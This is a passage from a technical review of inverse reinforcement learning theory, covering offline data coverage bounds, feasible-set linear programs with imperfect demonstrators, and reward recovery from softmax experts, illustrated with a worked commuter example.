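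The guarantee given by Lazzati and colleagues can fail when π^b does not take the expert's actions, although they count it as an advantage that the guarantee does not require this. Suppose the behavioural data contain only the side road, with its 0.5 chance of clear traffic, and the candidate reward counts only clear traffic. The algorithm treats the main road as unknown when it plans, so the lowest possible value of the best return is 0.5. It then subtracts the commuter's actual return of 0.8 and reports a best score of −0.3. Under the definition, the best score is 0, so the guarantee fails as stated. Estimating the transitions from both datasets together fixes this.

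### How much data, and the rarest visit

To estimate both scores for all rewards to within ε, CATY-OFF-IRL needs a number of behavioural trajectories of order

H⁴(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε² d_min),

times a further factor of log(1/δ) and smaller logarithmic terms. Here d_min is the smallest positive probability with which π^b visits any combination in Z. The number of demonstrations is the same as for CATY-IRL. For a single candidate reward, the factor S + log(1/δ) disappears and H⁴ becomes H⁵.

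The bound depends on the number of actions through d_min. The visit probabilities at one stage add up to 1, so 1/d_min is at least the number of state-action pairs that π^b covers at that stage. (The 2025 paper also prints this inequality reversed.) With 1,000 states, 10 actions, H = 20 and ε = 1, even uniform coverage gives d_min = 1/10,000 and a leading term of 1.6 × 10^12 trajectories, 20 times the online leading term. If π^b visits some pair in only one trajectory in a million, the bound is another 100 times larger.

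One rare state-action pair matters so much because an unseen action might lead anywhere, including straight to a state that π^b almost never reaches. The upper and lower values therefore depend on accurate estimates of the transitions from that state. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can need less data because it only has to find one good policy. Lazzati and colleagues cite an algorithm by Xie and colleagues (2021) that needs on the order of H³SC*/ε² episodes, where C* measures how well the data cover a single optimal policy.

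Small datasets are a particular problem for CATY-OFF-IRL because it treats a combination as known after one visit. Suppose someone drives down the side road for the first time and finds clear traffic. The estimated chance of clear traffic rises to 1, and both scores of "also enjoys the view" become 0.3. The true score is 0, so the drive has replaced a range that contained it (0 to 0.3) with a single wrong value.

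PIRLO, an algorithm in *Offline Inverse RL*, avoids this for the feasible set. It considers every transition model within a margin of the observed frequencies, and the margin shrinks with more visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the sub-feasible set contains only feasible rewards and its estimate of the super-feasible set contains all of them. This adds a term of order H⁶ to the number of trajectories needed. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO as a sanity check on rewards from other IRL algorithms, and tried it on highway driving data. The same margins would make sense for CATY-OFF-IRL, which has none.

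### The "bitter lesson"

Often the only recordings are the expert's own. If the expert is also deterministic, the learner never sees any other action in the states the expert visits. Lazzati and colleagues prove what they call a "bitter lesson" about this case: every reward in the sub-feasible set satisfies

r_h(s, π^E_h(s)) ≥ r_h(s,a)

for every action a in every state s that the expert visits at stage h. In other words, if a reward is certain to fit, the expert's action must already have the highest immediate reward.

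The learner cannot rule out that action a leads to the same distribution over next states as the expert's action. If it does, both actions have the same expected future reward, so the expert's action is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high as a's.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Under "wants clear traffic only", both roads have an immediate reward of 0, but the worst score is 0.2 because the side road might always be clear. Of the five candidates in the table, only "likes the main road for itself" is certain to fit. It attributes the commuter's choice of the main road to a liking for that road, which explains very little. Lazzati and colleagues say that IRL then comes close to behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, and that IRL inherits its limitations.

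Data from a more varied policy help. If the next-state distribution of one other action is known and differs from that of the expert's action, some reward in the sub-feasible set gives that other action a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

A positive threshold helps too. At Δ = 0.3, "also enjoys the view" passes on its worst score although the side road has the higher immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues describe the price as a larger possible error in the accepted rewards. The argument about identical futures, applied to all the expert's states at once, shows how large the threshold has to be (the papers do not give this bound):

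Σ_h Σ_s d^E_h(s) × (max_a r_h(s,a) − r_h(s,π^E_h(s))) ≤ C^w(r),

where d^E_h(s) is the probability that the expert is in state s at stage h. The left-hand side is the immediate reward that the expert passes up in an average episode. Consider a runner who gets up to train on twenty mornings, each time giving up 0.1 in comfort for the sake of a race. No threshold below 2 can accept that reward on its worst score, and a threshold of 2 also lets in rewards under which the runner really does lose 2. So the threshold works well for small sacrifices and badly for experts who give up a lot now for something later, who are the ones whose goals are hardest to guess from single actions.

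### Coverage in features instead of states

None of this carries over to large state spaces. In a continuous environment, a dataset may never contain the same state twice, so almost every state-action pair is unseen. An unseen action might lead anywhere, which makes the range between the best and worst scores too wide to be useful. The bound also fails, because d_min shrinks towards zero as the number of covered pairs grows. Lazzati and colleagues say that the method does not scale even in linear MDPs, because Z counts individual state-action pairs, and they leave a better notion of coverage to future work.

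The linear structure should help a great deal. In a linear MDP, if the features of an unseen state-action pair are a linear combination of features in the data, its transition distribution is the same combination of the corresponding distributions. In the town with ten thousand forks, the learner can predict traffic on all twenty thousand roads after seeing some with features (0.8, 0.2) and others with (0.5, 0.5).

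Even partial coverage narrows the range. Say the data contain only roads with features (0.8, 0.2), and the observer knows that μ_h consists of two probability distributions. The features of the side road can be written as

(0.5, 0.5) = 0.625 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.375 × (0, 1),

so the learner already knows five eighths of what happens there. The chance of clear traffic on the side road must lie between 0.5 and 0.875, where before it could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst score of "also enjoys the view" falls from 0.3 to 0.175, although nobody has driven on a side road.

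The bitter lesson can also no longer hold when a deterministic expert passes many different forks. The expert may take roads with features (0.8, 0.2) at some forks and (0.5, 0.5) at others. The expert's own drives then determine where all the other roads lead, and the argument about identical futures no longer applies.

Offline reinforcement learning has a standard measure of this kind of coverage. Let Λ_h be the average of φφᵀ over the pairs that π^b visits at stage h. Its smallest eigenvalue λ measures how well the data cover the least covered direction in feature space. If half the recorded roads have features (0.8, 0.2) and half have (0.5, 0.5), λ is about 0.04. By comparison, with twenty thousand roads, d_min is at most 0.00005.

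Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, estimate values in linear MDPs by regression and then subtract a penalty proportional to

√(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s,a) / n),

where n is the number of trajectories. The penalty is large for actions whose features the data cover badly. Subtracting it gives a lower bound on the best achievable return, and adding it would give an upper bound. Subtracting the expert's estimated return from both would then give a range for the score, much as CATY-OFF-IRL does. By the usual regression bounds, and ignoring logarithms, the range should shrink to width ε after about H⁴d²/(λε²) trajectories, however many states there are. This is a sketch from existing parts, and Lazzati and colleagues do not work it out. It would also give a wider range than the exact best and worst scores over all linear models. Those are harder to compute,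 because the same μ_h governs every pair, so an algorithm can't choose the outcome of each unseen action separately.

*What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that when only the Q-functions are linear, and not the transitions, estimating the return of one policy can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if the data cover all feature directions well. In linear mixture MDPs, coverage depends on the feature map as well as on the policy that collected the data, according to *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026). If the map fails a condition called uniform learnability, the offline data are uninformative whatever that policy was.

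*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines feasible sets, fixed data and function approximation. It shows that the feasible set shrinks steadily as demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators accumulate, and it proposes an offline algorithm for high-dimensional environments, with experiments on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model. The paper narrows the set by adding demonstrators, whereas the best and worst scores take the demonstrations as given and measure how much the missing transitions could matter.

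## Feasible-set constraints as a training loss for neural networks

CATY-IRL and its offline counterpart score rewards that they are given. Using these scores to search for a reward is awkward, because each new candidate requires solving another planning problem and the search may end at the all-zero reward. Linear programming removes the first difficulty by expressing a reward's fit to the demonstrations as linear inequalities, which a solver can handle directly and which can also serve as a training loss for a neural network.

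### Fit as a linear program

Work on this approach mostly uses discounted MDPs, which have no last stage. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying the total discounted reward by 1 − γ makes the return a weighted average of rewards. A policy's occupancy measure d(s,a) then sums to 1, and the policy's return is Σ d(s,a) r(s,a).

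Take any function v that assigns a number to each state and satisfies the Bellman inequalities

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) v(s')

for every state s and action a. Then v(s) is at least as high as anything a policy can collect from s onwards. If the start value (1 − γ) Σ_s d_0(s) v(s) equals the expert's return, no policy can beat the expert, so the reward is feasible. The converse also holds, because under a feasible reward the optimal value function meets both conditions. A reward therefore fits exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities and leaves no gap between its start value and the expert's return.

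Now allow a gap of ε:

(1 − γ) Σ_s d_0(s) v(s) − Σ_{s,a} d^E(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε.

A suitable v exists exactly when the expert's shortfall is at most ε, so ε is the same as the compatibility threshold Δ. The commuter makes only two decisions, so we can leave out discounting. If clear traffic is worth 1 and the view 0.35, then v must be at least 1 for clear traffic, 0 for the jam and 0.85 at the fork, because the side road returns 0.85. The commuter's return is 0.8, so the smallest possible gap is 0.05, which equals the score.

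Both r and v enter this form linearly, so a solver can treat both as unknowns and search over all rewards and value functions at once, without computing an optimal policy. The amount by which v(s) exceeds the right-hand side of its inequality is the penalty A from the 2021 recipe for feasible rewards, and the gap is the average of this penalty over the expert's visits.

### Estimating the set from the expert's recordings

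*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds an offline method on these inequalities. The learner has only N recorded expert trajectories. It multiplies each Bellman inequality by an estimate of how often the expert visits that state-action pair, replaces the unknown transition probabilities with observed frequencies, and loosens the linear program slightly to allow for sampling error. The resulting set of rewards is convex, has flat sides, and is easy to search.

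The main theorem compares the expert with policies that visit no state-action pair more than B times as often as the expert does. With high probability, no such policy beats the expert under any reward in the estimated set by more than the permitted gap plus two terms. The first is of order B√(SA/N), for S states, A actions and N trajectories, and the second vanishes as the trajectories get longer. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and B = 10, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes on the order of 10^8 trajectories.

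The theorem as printed is stronger than this. It sets the visit ratio to 0 for any pair the expert never visits, so the comparison also includes policies that use untried actions. The commuter example provides a counterexample, which is not in the paper. Suppose the recordings contain only the main road, the reward counts only clear traffic, and the side road is in fact always clear. The side-road policy meets clear traffic 1.25 times as often as the commuter, so it is in the comparison set for B = 1.25, and it earns 0.2 more reward than the commuter before discounting. But the inequality for the side road is multiplied by zero, so the method accepts the reward even with unlimited recordings. The proof requires the comparison policies to take only actions that the expert sometimes takes. If the expert is deterministic, the only such policy is the expert's own, so the guarantee holds trivially.

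The method still produces sensible rewards in practice, partly because it gives a reward of 0 to every pair the expert never visits. The all-zero reward always belongs to the set. To avoid selecting it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that maximises the difference in return between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

In tests on random environments with 10 states and two actions, with 200 runs for each sample size, the method generally did better than a maximum-likelihood method. The test was favourable because the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other in every state. The best action therefore always had the higher immediate reward, and a learner could find the right policy just by rewarding whatever the expert did.

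### Several imperfect demonstrators

A second demonstrator can add information if we know roughly how good they are. Poiani, Curti and colleagues studied an optimal expert accompanied by weaker ones, each with a known limit on how much they lose, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024). Suppose the commuter is optimal and a colleague with the same goals takes the side road, losing at most 0.2. The main road's lead must then be between 0 and 0.2. This rules out a commuter who likes the main road for itself, since the lead would then be 1. The colleague is informative because they behave differently and still do nearly as well, whereas a weak expert who copied the optimal one would add nothing.

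*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the optimal expert. Each of K demonstrators comes with a declared bound ε_k on their shortfall, and a reward is acceptable if it respects all K bounds. In the linear program, each demonstrator contributes one inequality:

(1 − γ) Σ_s d_0(s) v(s) − Σ_{s,a} d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k.

The same function v applies to every demonstrator, because the best achievable return depends only on the reward. If the main-road driver's return may fall short of the best by up to 0.05 and the side-road driver's by up to 0.25, the main road's return minus the side road's must lie between −0.05 and 0.25, even though neither driver has to be optimal.

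The theory fixes the scale of rewards by requiring them to be nonnegative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than their largest shortfall under any reward still in the set. The paper also gives a condition that is easier to check. It uses the reward that is 1/n on each of the n pairs seen so far and 0 elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but a new demonstrator who spends a share α of the time on unseen pairs loses α/n. The set therefore shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/n. With 1,000 pairs seen and α = 0.3, this threshold is 0.0003, which is small because each seen pair has a reward of only 0.001.

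### When the set closes in on the right rewards

Shrinking the set is useful only if it shrinks towards rewards that explain optimal behaviour. Let d* be the unobserved occupancy measure of the true optimal policy. The paper measures how poorly the remaining rewards explain optimal behaviour by the largest shortfall of d* under any of them. Both of its recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds do not exclude any of the rewards the learner is looking for.

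The first theorem covers demonstrators who are close to optimal. The mismatch is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d can be any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and ε is the same average of their bounds. The averaged behaviour loses at most ε, and since no reward exceeds 1, moving from d to d* changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁. For example, a demonstrator who spends 5 per cent of the time on the wrong pairs is at a distance of 0.1 from d*. With a bound of 0.05, the mismatch is at most 0.15.

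The second theorem does not need anyone to be near the optimum. Take a bad reward r̃, under which d* falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is another reward r′ that makes d* optimal, and a demonstrator k whose shortfall under r′ is between ε_k − δ and ε_k, so that the bound is nearly tight. Suppose also that (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) > 0, meaning that a change from r′ to r̃ increases the optimum's advantage over demonstrator k. The shortfall of demonstrator k under r̃ is the sum of three terms:

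- the shortfall of d* under r̃, which is more than δ;
- (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k), which is positive;
- the shortfall of demonstrator k under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ.

The sum exceeds ε_k, so the set excludes r̃. If every bad reward has such an r′ and such a demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ.

The paper describes this condition as "sufficient coverage", but demonstrators can cover everything between them and still fail it. Here is an example that the paper does not contain. A driver meets one of five forks at random and makes one decision, which is right or wrong. Each of five demonstrators is right at a different fork and wrong at the other four. Together they show the right action everywhere. Now compare the true reward, which is 1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones, with its reverse. (Dividing both by 5 makes them sum to 1 and changes nothing in the comparison.)

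| Reward | Best return | Each demonstrator's return | Shortfall | Lead over an always-wrong driver | Lead over a coin-flipping driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The reversed reward explains the demonstrators better than the true one, so any bounds that admit the true reward also admit its reverse. More demonstrators of the same kind would not rule out the reversed reward.

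The choice of a single reward from the set can still decide between rewarding right actions and rewarding wrong ones. As in the 2024 method, the learner picks the reward that maximises the average demonstrator's lead over a baseline policy. It picks a reward for right actions if the baseline driver is always wrong, but a reward for wrong actions if the baseline driver flips a coin. The paper requires a baseline substantially worse than the demonstrators, which rules out the coin flipper because it is better than these demonstrators. But the paper also suggests a uniformly random policy when no natural baseline is available, and someone who doesn't know the goal may find it hard to tell whether that policy is bad enough.

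The paper offers two other ways to narrow the set. One uses known differences in performance between pairs of demonstrators, which rule out constant rewards. The other makes every action that no demonstrator takes look worse by a margin. This second method is related to choosing from the interior of the set, as methods based on reward centroids do, but it assumes that untried actions are bad, which the data cannot confirm.

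### The neural-network loss

A linear program with one value for each state is impossible to write down for a continuous environment. The paper therefore represents r and v by neural networks and replaces the constraints with penalties. The networks are trained to minimise

L(r,v) = − Σ_{s,a} (d̄(s,a) − d_base(s,a)) r(s,a)
 + λ_sub × (1/K) Σ_k ρ( (1 − γ) Σ_s d_0(s) v(s) − Σ_{s,a} d_k(s,a) r(s,a) − ε_k )
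 + λ_bell × average over the data of ρ( r(s,a) + γ v(s') − v(s) ).

The first line favours rewards that put the average demonstrator d̄ far ahead of the baseline. The second penalises any demonstrator's shortfall beyond the declared bound, and the third penalises violations of the Bellman inequalities. All occupancy measures are estimated from recordings, and v(s') stands for the average of v over the recorded next states. The function ρ(x) is zero for negative x and x² otherwise, and the weights λ_sub and λ_bell set the strength of the penalties. Rewards stay between 0 and 1 but no longer have to sum to 1.

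The theorems above concern exact constraints in the tabular case, and none of them carries over to this loss. One reason is that the rest of the loss can outweigh the penalty for violating a constraint. Suppose ten drivers each choose once among five roads, with true values of 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. One driver takes the best road and has a declared bound of 0. The other nine take the second-best road and have a declared bound of 0.5, which is accurate. The baseline picks a road at random, which is legitimate because its average value is 0.3, below the drivers' average of 0.55. With exact constraints, no accepted reward ranks the second-best road above the best, because the first driver must be optimal. But with both weights equal to 1, the loss is smallest when the learned reward is about 0.44 for the best road and 1 for the second-best. This happens because the nine drivers dominate the first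 line of the loss, while the first driver's penalty has a weight of only a tenth in the second line. A larger λ_sub would reduce the error.

The paper criticises maximum-entropy IRL, which fits a reward by predicting the demonstrators' actions, for this same weakness. It gives a case with one good demonstrator and so many bad ones that the likelihood favours the wrong action, while the exact feasible set remains accurate. The five-road example, which is not from the paper, shows that the neural loss is more vulnerable to this problem than the exact feasible set.

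The Bellman penalty is an even weaker replacement because it applies only to recorded state-action pairs. If an unrecorded action leads to a valuable state, nothing forces v to reflect that value. The start value can then be too low, which makes the demonstrators look closer to optimal than they are. This is the coverage problem of offline IRL, which a larger network does not solve.

Random transitions cause another difficulty. In a large environment, most state-action pairs occur only once in the data, so a single observed next state replaces the average over all possible next states. Squaring the violation then penalises random variation in the next state as well as real violations. This problem does not arise in text generation, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new token.

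*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) uses the same linear program in continuous environments, with costs in place of rewards. If the Bellman inequalities fail by at most ε everywhere and the gap is at most ε, the expert's total discounted cost is within (2 − γ)ε/(1 − γ) of the best, or 101ε for γ = 0.99. A guarantee with sampled constraints must therefore bound the violation over the whole space, because a small average violation on recorded data does not limit violations elsewhere.

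To extend the constraints from sampled points to all points, the method assumes that costs and transitions are smooth and represents costs and values as weighted sums of known functions. It also samples from the whole space, using a generative model where the transitions are unknown. A neural network trained on a fixed dataset doesn't automatically meet any of these conditions. Even when they are met, the number of sampled constraints grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For the helicopter's twelve state coordinates alone, halving ε multiplies that number by about 4,000. In experiments with one state coordinate and one action coordinate, the method needed far fewer samples than the theory requires.

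Training also produces only one reward rather than a set. To find other rewards that fit the demonstrations, a user would have to train again with a different baseline or different bounds, and would still find only a few.

### A grid world with portals

The first experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* tests the exact linear program, not the neural loss. The environment is a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each move the agent from an entrance to an exit. Each demonstrator knows only some of the portals, walks as if the others did not exist, and supplies 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The researchers set every bound to 0.1 and repeated the experiment on 20 random maps. The metric is the shortfall of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

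| Demonstrators | Method | Shortfall with 1 | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one portal more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first case, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is optimal, so the low final number is unsurprising. The second case is more impressive because no demonstrator knows more than one portal. The paper presents this result as a prediction of the coverage theorem, but it does not check whether the theorem's condition holds on these maps.

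Another limitation of the measure is that a constant reward would get a perfect 0, because it makes every policy optimal. The method's objective discourages constant rewards, but the reported numbers don't measure how clearly the learned reward separates the optimal policy from worse ones. Training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its return under the true reward would have tested this directly.

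### Arithmetic with tools

The second experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each task is an arithmetic question that takes one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of the five demonstrators knows one tool. For the others, it writes "unknown" in place of the tool's name but gives the correct numbers. The baseline writes "unknown" every time. The experiment uses 2,000 tasks for training and 200 for validation.

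The experiments used a variant of the loss in which a single network predicts the advantage, the (never positive) difference in value between taking an action and behaving optimally. They did not train separate reward and value networks, so the loss with explicit r and v is untested in the paper.

In the evaluation, the network scored the correct answer and a copy with one wrong tool name, and the win rate measured how often the correct answer scored higher. Over 10 runs, the win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five, and averaged 0.702. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected from random scores, so it usually scored the wrong answer higher. This would be expected from its training data, in which most of the tool calls were wrong.

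A win rate above one half shows that the network learned something about which tool belongs where. The test errors use real tool names, so penalising the word "unknown" would not be enough to achieve it. But the measure compares only two answers per task, so it does not show that the correct answer scores highest among all possible answers. Nobody trained a model to maximise the score, and doing so might well produce a wrong answer that scores higher than the correct one.

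The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the feasible-set constraints. Only the new method used the baseline's answers, which amount to labelled examples of bad behaviour. The set-up closely resembles the five forks, where the constraints could not distinguish the true reward from its reverse but the always-wrong baseline could. The paper reports no run without the two penalties, so the first line of the loss may account for much of the improvement.

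### Declaring how bad the demonstrators are

The method requires a bound for every demonstrator before the reward is known. A bound that is too low excludes the true reward. If a bound is too high, it has no effect, and the coverage theorem, which requires nearly tight bounds, no longer applies.

Scaling rewards to sum to 1 makes the bound on the demonstrator's loss harder to set. A manager may know that a driver loses about ten minutes a day, but converting that loss to the theory's scale depends on the unknown reward. In the grid world, even a bound of 0.1 is loose. No return can exceed the largest single reward, so every reward function with no value above 0.1 satisfies the bound automatically. This includes any reward spread evenly over ten or more of the 2,000 state-action pairs.

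When the bounds are unknown, the paper recommends tuning them by starting with generous values and lowering them while monitoring the penalties and the performance on validation data. In the tabular version, the user can't tell from the constraints alone that a bound is too low, because the constant reward satisfies all of them even when every bound is 0. The user needs other evidence of what good behaviour looks like, and validation performance can provide it only if someone already knows how to measure performance.

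Other methods estimate the demonstrators' quality from the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) assumes that each demonstrator acts on a distorted version of the reward with some randomness, and fits the distortion and randomness along with the reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) gives each demonstrator an unknown level of expertise between 0 and 1, treats their behaviour as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal actions, and learns a policy but no reward. Both replace the declared bounds with a model of how people make mistakes, and that model can be wrong. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, for instance, all demonstrators share the same suboptimal behaviour and differ only in how often they show it. Two demonstrators with equal expertise would therefore behave identically, which is not true of drivers who each know a different portal.

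## Noisy experts: learning a reward by predicting actions

In the most widely used model of an imperfect expert, the expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. How often the expert takes an action is then evidence of how good it is. This assumption also links the expert's behaviour in one state to its behaviour in others, which helps when there are too many states to visit them all.

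### The softmax expert

In the entropy-regularised model, the expert maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where λ is a positive number called the temperature. The best policy is then a softmax rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_{a'} exp(Q(s,a')/λ).

Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows, including future entropy. Every action has a positive probability, and better actions are more likely. As λ approaches zero, the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action.

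Under the commuter's original reward, the main road leads by 0.2. To keep the sums short, suppose there is only one possible action at the second stage. With λ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the main road are e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so the commuter takes it on 88 per cent of mornings. An observer who knows λ can work backwards from the 88 per cent:

r(main) − r(side) + 0.3 × (r(clear) − r(jam)) = 0.2.

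For an optimal commuter, this equation was only an inequality. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because a commuter with that reward would be indifferent and take each road half the time. But there is still only one equation for four unknowns.

Economists derived the same rule from different assumptions. In dynamic discrete choice models, such as Rust's 1987 model of bus engine replacement, the agent always picks the best option, but the value of each option includes a random shock that only the agent can see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. The same data can therefore come from an agent who makes mistakes or from one with good reasons that the observer can't see.

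### Every reward that fits

Let v(s) be the best total that the expert can expect from state s onwards, including entropy. It equals λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so taking logarithms in the softmax rule gives

Q(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s).

By definition, Q(s,a) is also r(s,a) + γE[v(s')], where s' is the next state. Setting the two expressions equal gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Every reward that explains the policy has this form, and every reward of this form explains the policy. If r is defined by the formula for any function v, and Q = v + λ log π, then λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) equals v(s) because action probabilities sum to 1, and the softmax rule applied to Q returns π. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that the rewards that explain the policy are exactly the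 ones the formula produces. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch had already published such a description in 2021.

The formula resembles Metelli and colleagues' recipe for an optimal expert, which leaves both the values and the penalties free. For a softmax expert, the data determine the penalty for each action, −λ log π(a|s), and only the values v remain free. A program still can't list all these rewards, but it can construct any of them from a policy, a transition model and a choice of v. The simplest choice, v = 0, gives the reward λ log π(a|s).

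### What changes in a linear MDP

In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the features φ(s,a). The softmax expert's Q-function is therefore linear too, and at each stage h

π_h(a|s) is proportional to exp(⟨φ(s,a), w_h⟩/λ)

for some vector w_h of d numbers. Policies of this kind are log-linear. Once the learner has the d numbers for each stage, it can predict the expert's behaviour in every state, including states where nobody has seen the expert act.

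The impossibility proof for the feasible set relied on experts who deviate in a single state. No softmax expert can do that in the proof's one-feature example, because each action has the same features in every state. The expert must therefore play a1 with the same probability in every state, and demonstrations from a few states are enough to estimate that probability.

Estimating w_h amounts to logistic regression, a standard classification method. The classifier predicts the expert's action from the state. CATY-IRL also solves a classification problem, but it classifies candidate rewards by whether they fit the expert.

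Researchers used this second kind of classification for IRL well before the recent theory. In 2012, Klein, Geist and colleagues published SCIRL, short for structured classification-based IRL. It trains a classifier that scores each action by a weighted sum of the features the expert can expect to collect after taking it, then uses the same weights for the reward. In 2013 the group published a second method, which trains a classifier and then uses regression to turn its scores into rewards. Neither method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward.

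### Choosing v with a normalisation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) combines classification and regression for a softmax expert, in a method called GenPQR. To select one reward, the user chooses a reference policy μ and a number g(s) for each state, and requires

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If μ always takes the same action, this fixes the reward of that action, called an anchor. Economists often give doing nothing a reward of zero. If μ is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero.

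One such condition per state is enough to determine v. The paper measures rewards in units of the temperature, so λ = 1. Substituting the reward formula into the condition gives

v(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) × (g(s) − log π(a|s) + γE[v(s')]).

This is the ordinary equation for the value of the policy μ when the reward is g − log π. It contains no maximum over actions, so the learner only has to evaluate μ, not find an optimal policy. GenPQR does this in three steps.

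1. Train a classifier on the expert's actions and let û(s,a) be the logarithm of its predicted probability.
2. Start with Q̂ = 0. For each recorded transition from s to s' under action a, compute the target û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ_{a'} μ(a'|s') Q̂(s',a'). Fit a new Q̂ to these targets by regression, and repeat a few times.
3. Return r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Σ_{a'} μ(a'|s) Q̂(s,a') + g(s).

Any method that predicts probabilities can serve as the classifier, and any regression method can fit Q̂. The data must include the state that followed each action, but the learner doesn't need an explicit model of the transitions.

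The commuter example shows how much depends on the normalisation. With λ = 0.1, the following rewards all explain a commuter who takes the main road on 88 per cent of mornings. The last column is again for the case where the council has widened the side road.

| What fixes v | Main road | Side road | Clear | Jam | Lead of main road today | Lead after widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 everywhere | −0.01 | −0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
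| Main road, clear and jam all worth 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Main road 0, clear 1, jam 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Main road 0, clear 0, jam 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

The third row is the commuter's true reward, and the method recovers it exactly if the user already knows the reward for being in traffic. The demonstrations can't reveal that reward because the second stage has only one action, so g alone determines it. Setting the anchor's reward to zero everywhere assumes that the commuter doesn't mind jams.

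All four rewards give the main road the same lead today. In any environment, adding v(s) − γE[v(s')] to the reward adds v(s_0) to every policy's expected discounted return, where s_0 is the starting state. The difference in return between any two policies is therefore the same under every reward that fits. The GenPQR paper and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) both prove this. The logarithm of the policy can therefore serve as the reward when comparing policies in the environment of the demonstrations with the expert's own discount factor. Normalisation matters only when the transitions or the discount factor change.

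### How accurate the reward is

The error bound for GenPQR measures the average error over the states and actions in the expert's data, as the square root of the mean squared error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

(√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ)) × ( ε + √(D_Q/n) + √(D_π/(p n)) ),

where n is the number of recorded transitions. D_Q and D_π measure the complexity of the regression model and the classifier, and ε is the error that remains because the regression model can't represent its targets exactly. C₁ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s). C₂ measures how well the data cover the states and actions that matter for evaluating μ. The last quantity, p, is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action in any state.

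The number of states doesn't appear. In a linear MDP, ε can be zero because the future part of every target is linear in the features, so the learner can add û − g separately and fit only d coefficients.

The constants can still be large. Suppose the expert takes the anchor action a tenth of the time. Then C₁ is 10, C₂ is at least 10, and with γ = 0.9 the factor in front is at least 100. If D_Q and D_π are both 100 and p is 0.1, the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only after more than 10⁹ transitions.

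A nearly optimal expert makes the problem worse because p becomes tiny. At λ = 0.01, the commuter takes the side road about once in 485 million mornings. An observer who never sees this learns only that the main road's lead is large compared with λ. The method estimates the size of the lead from how often the expert departs from the best action, so an expert who rarely does so provides little data.

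In practice, GenPQR replaces very small predicted probabilities with a minimum value, about 0.01 in the experiments. This limits the penalty for any action to about 4.6 temperature units. If the expert avoids an action much more strongly than that, the recovered reward understates how bad the action is.

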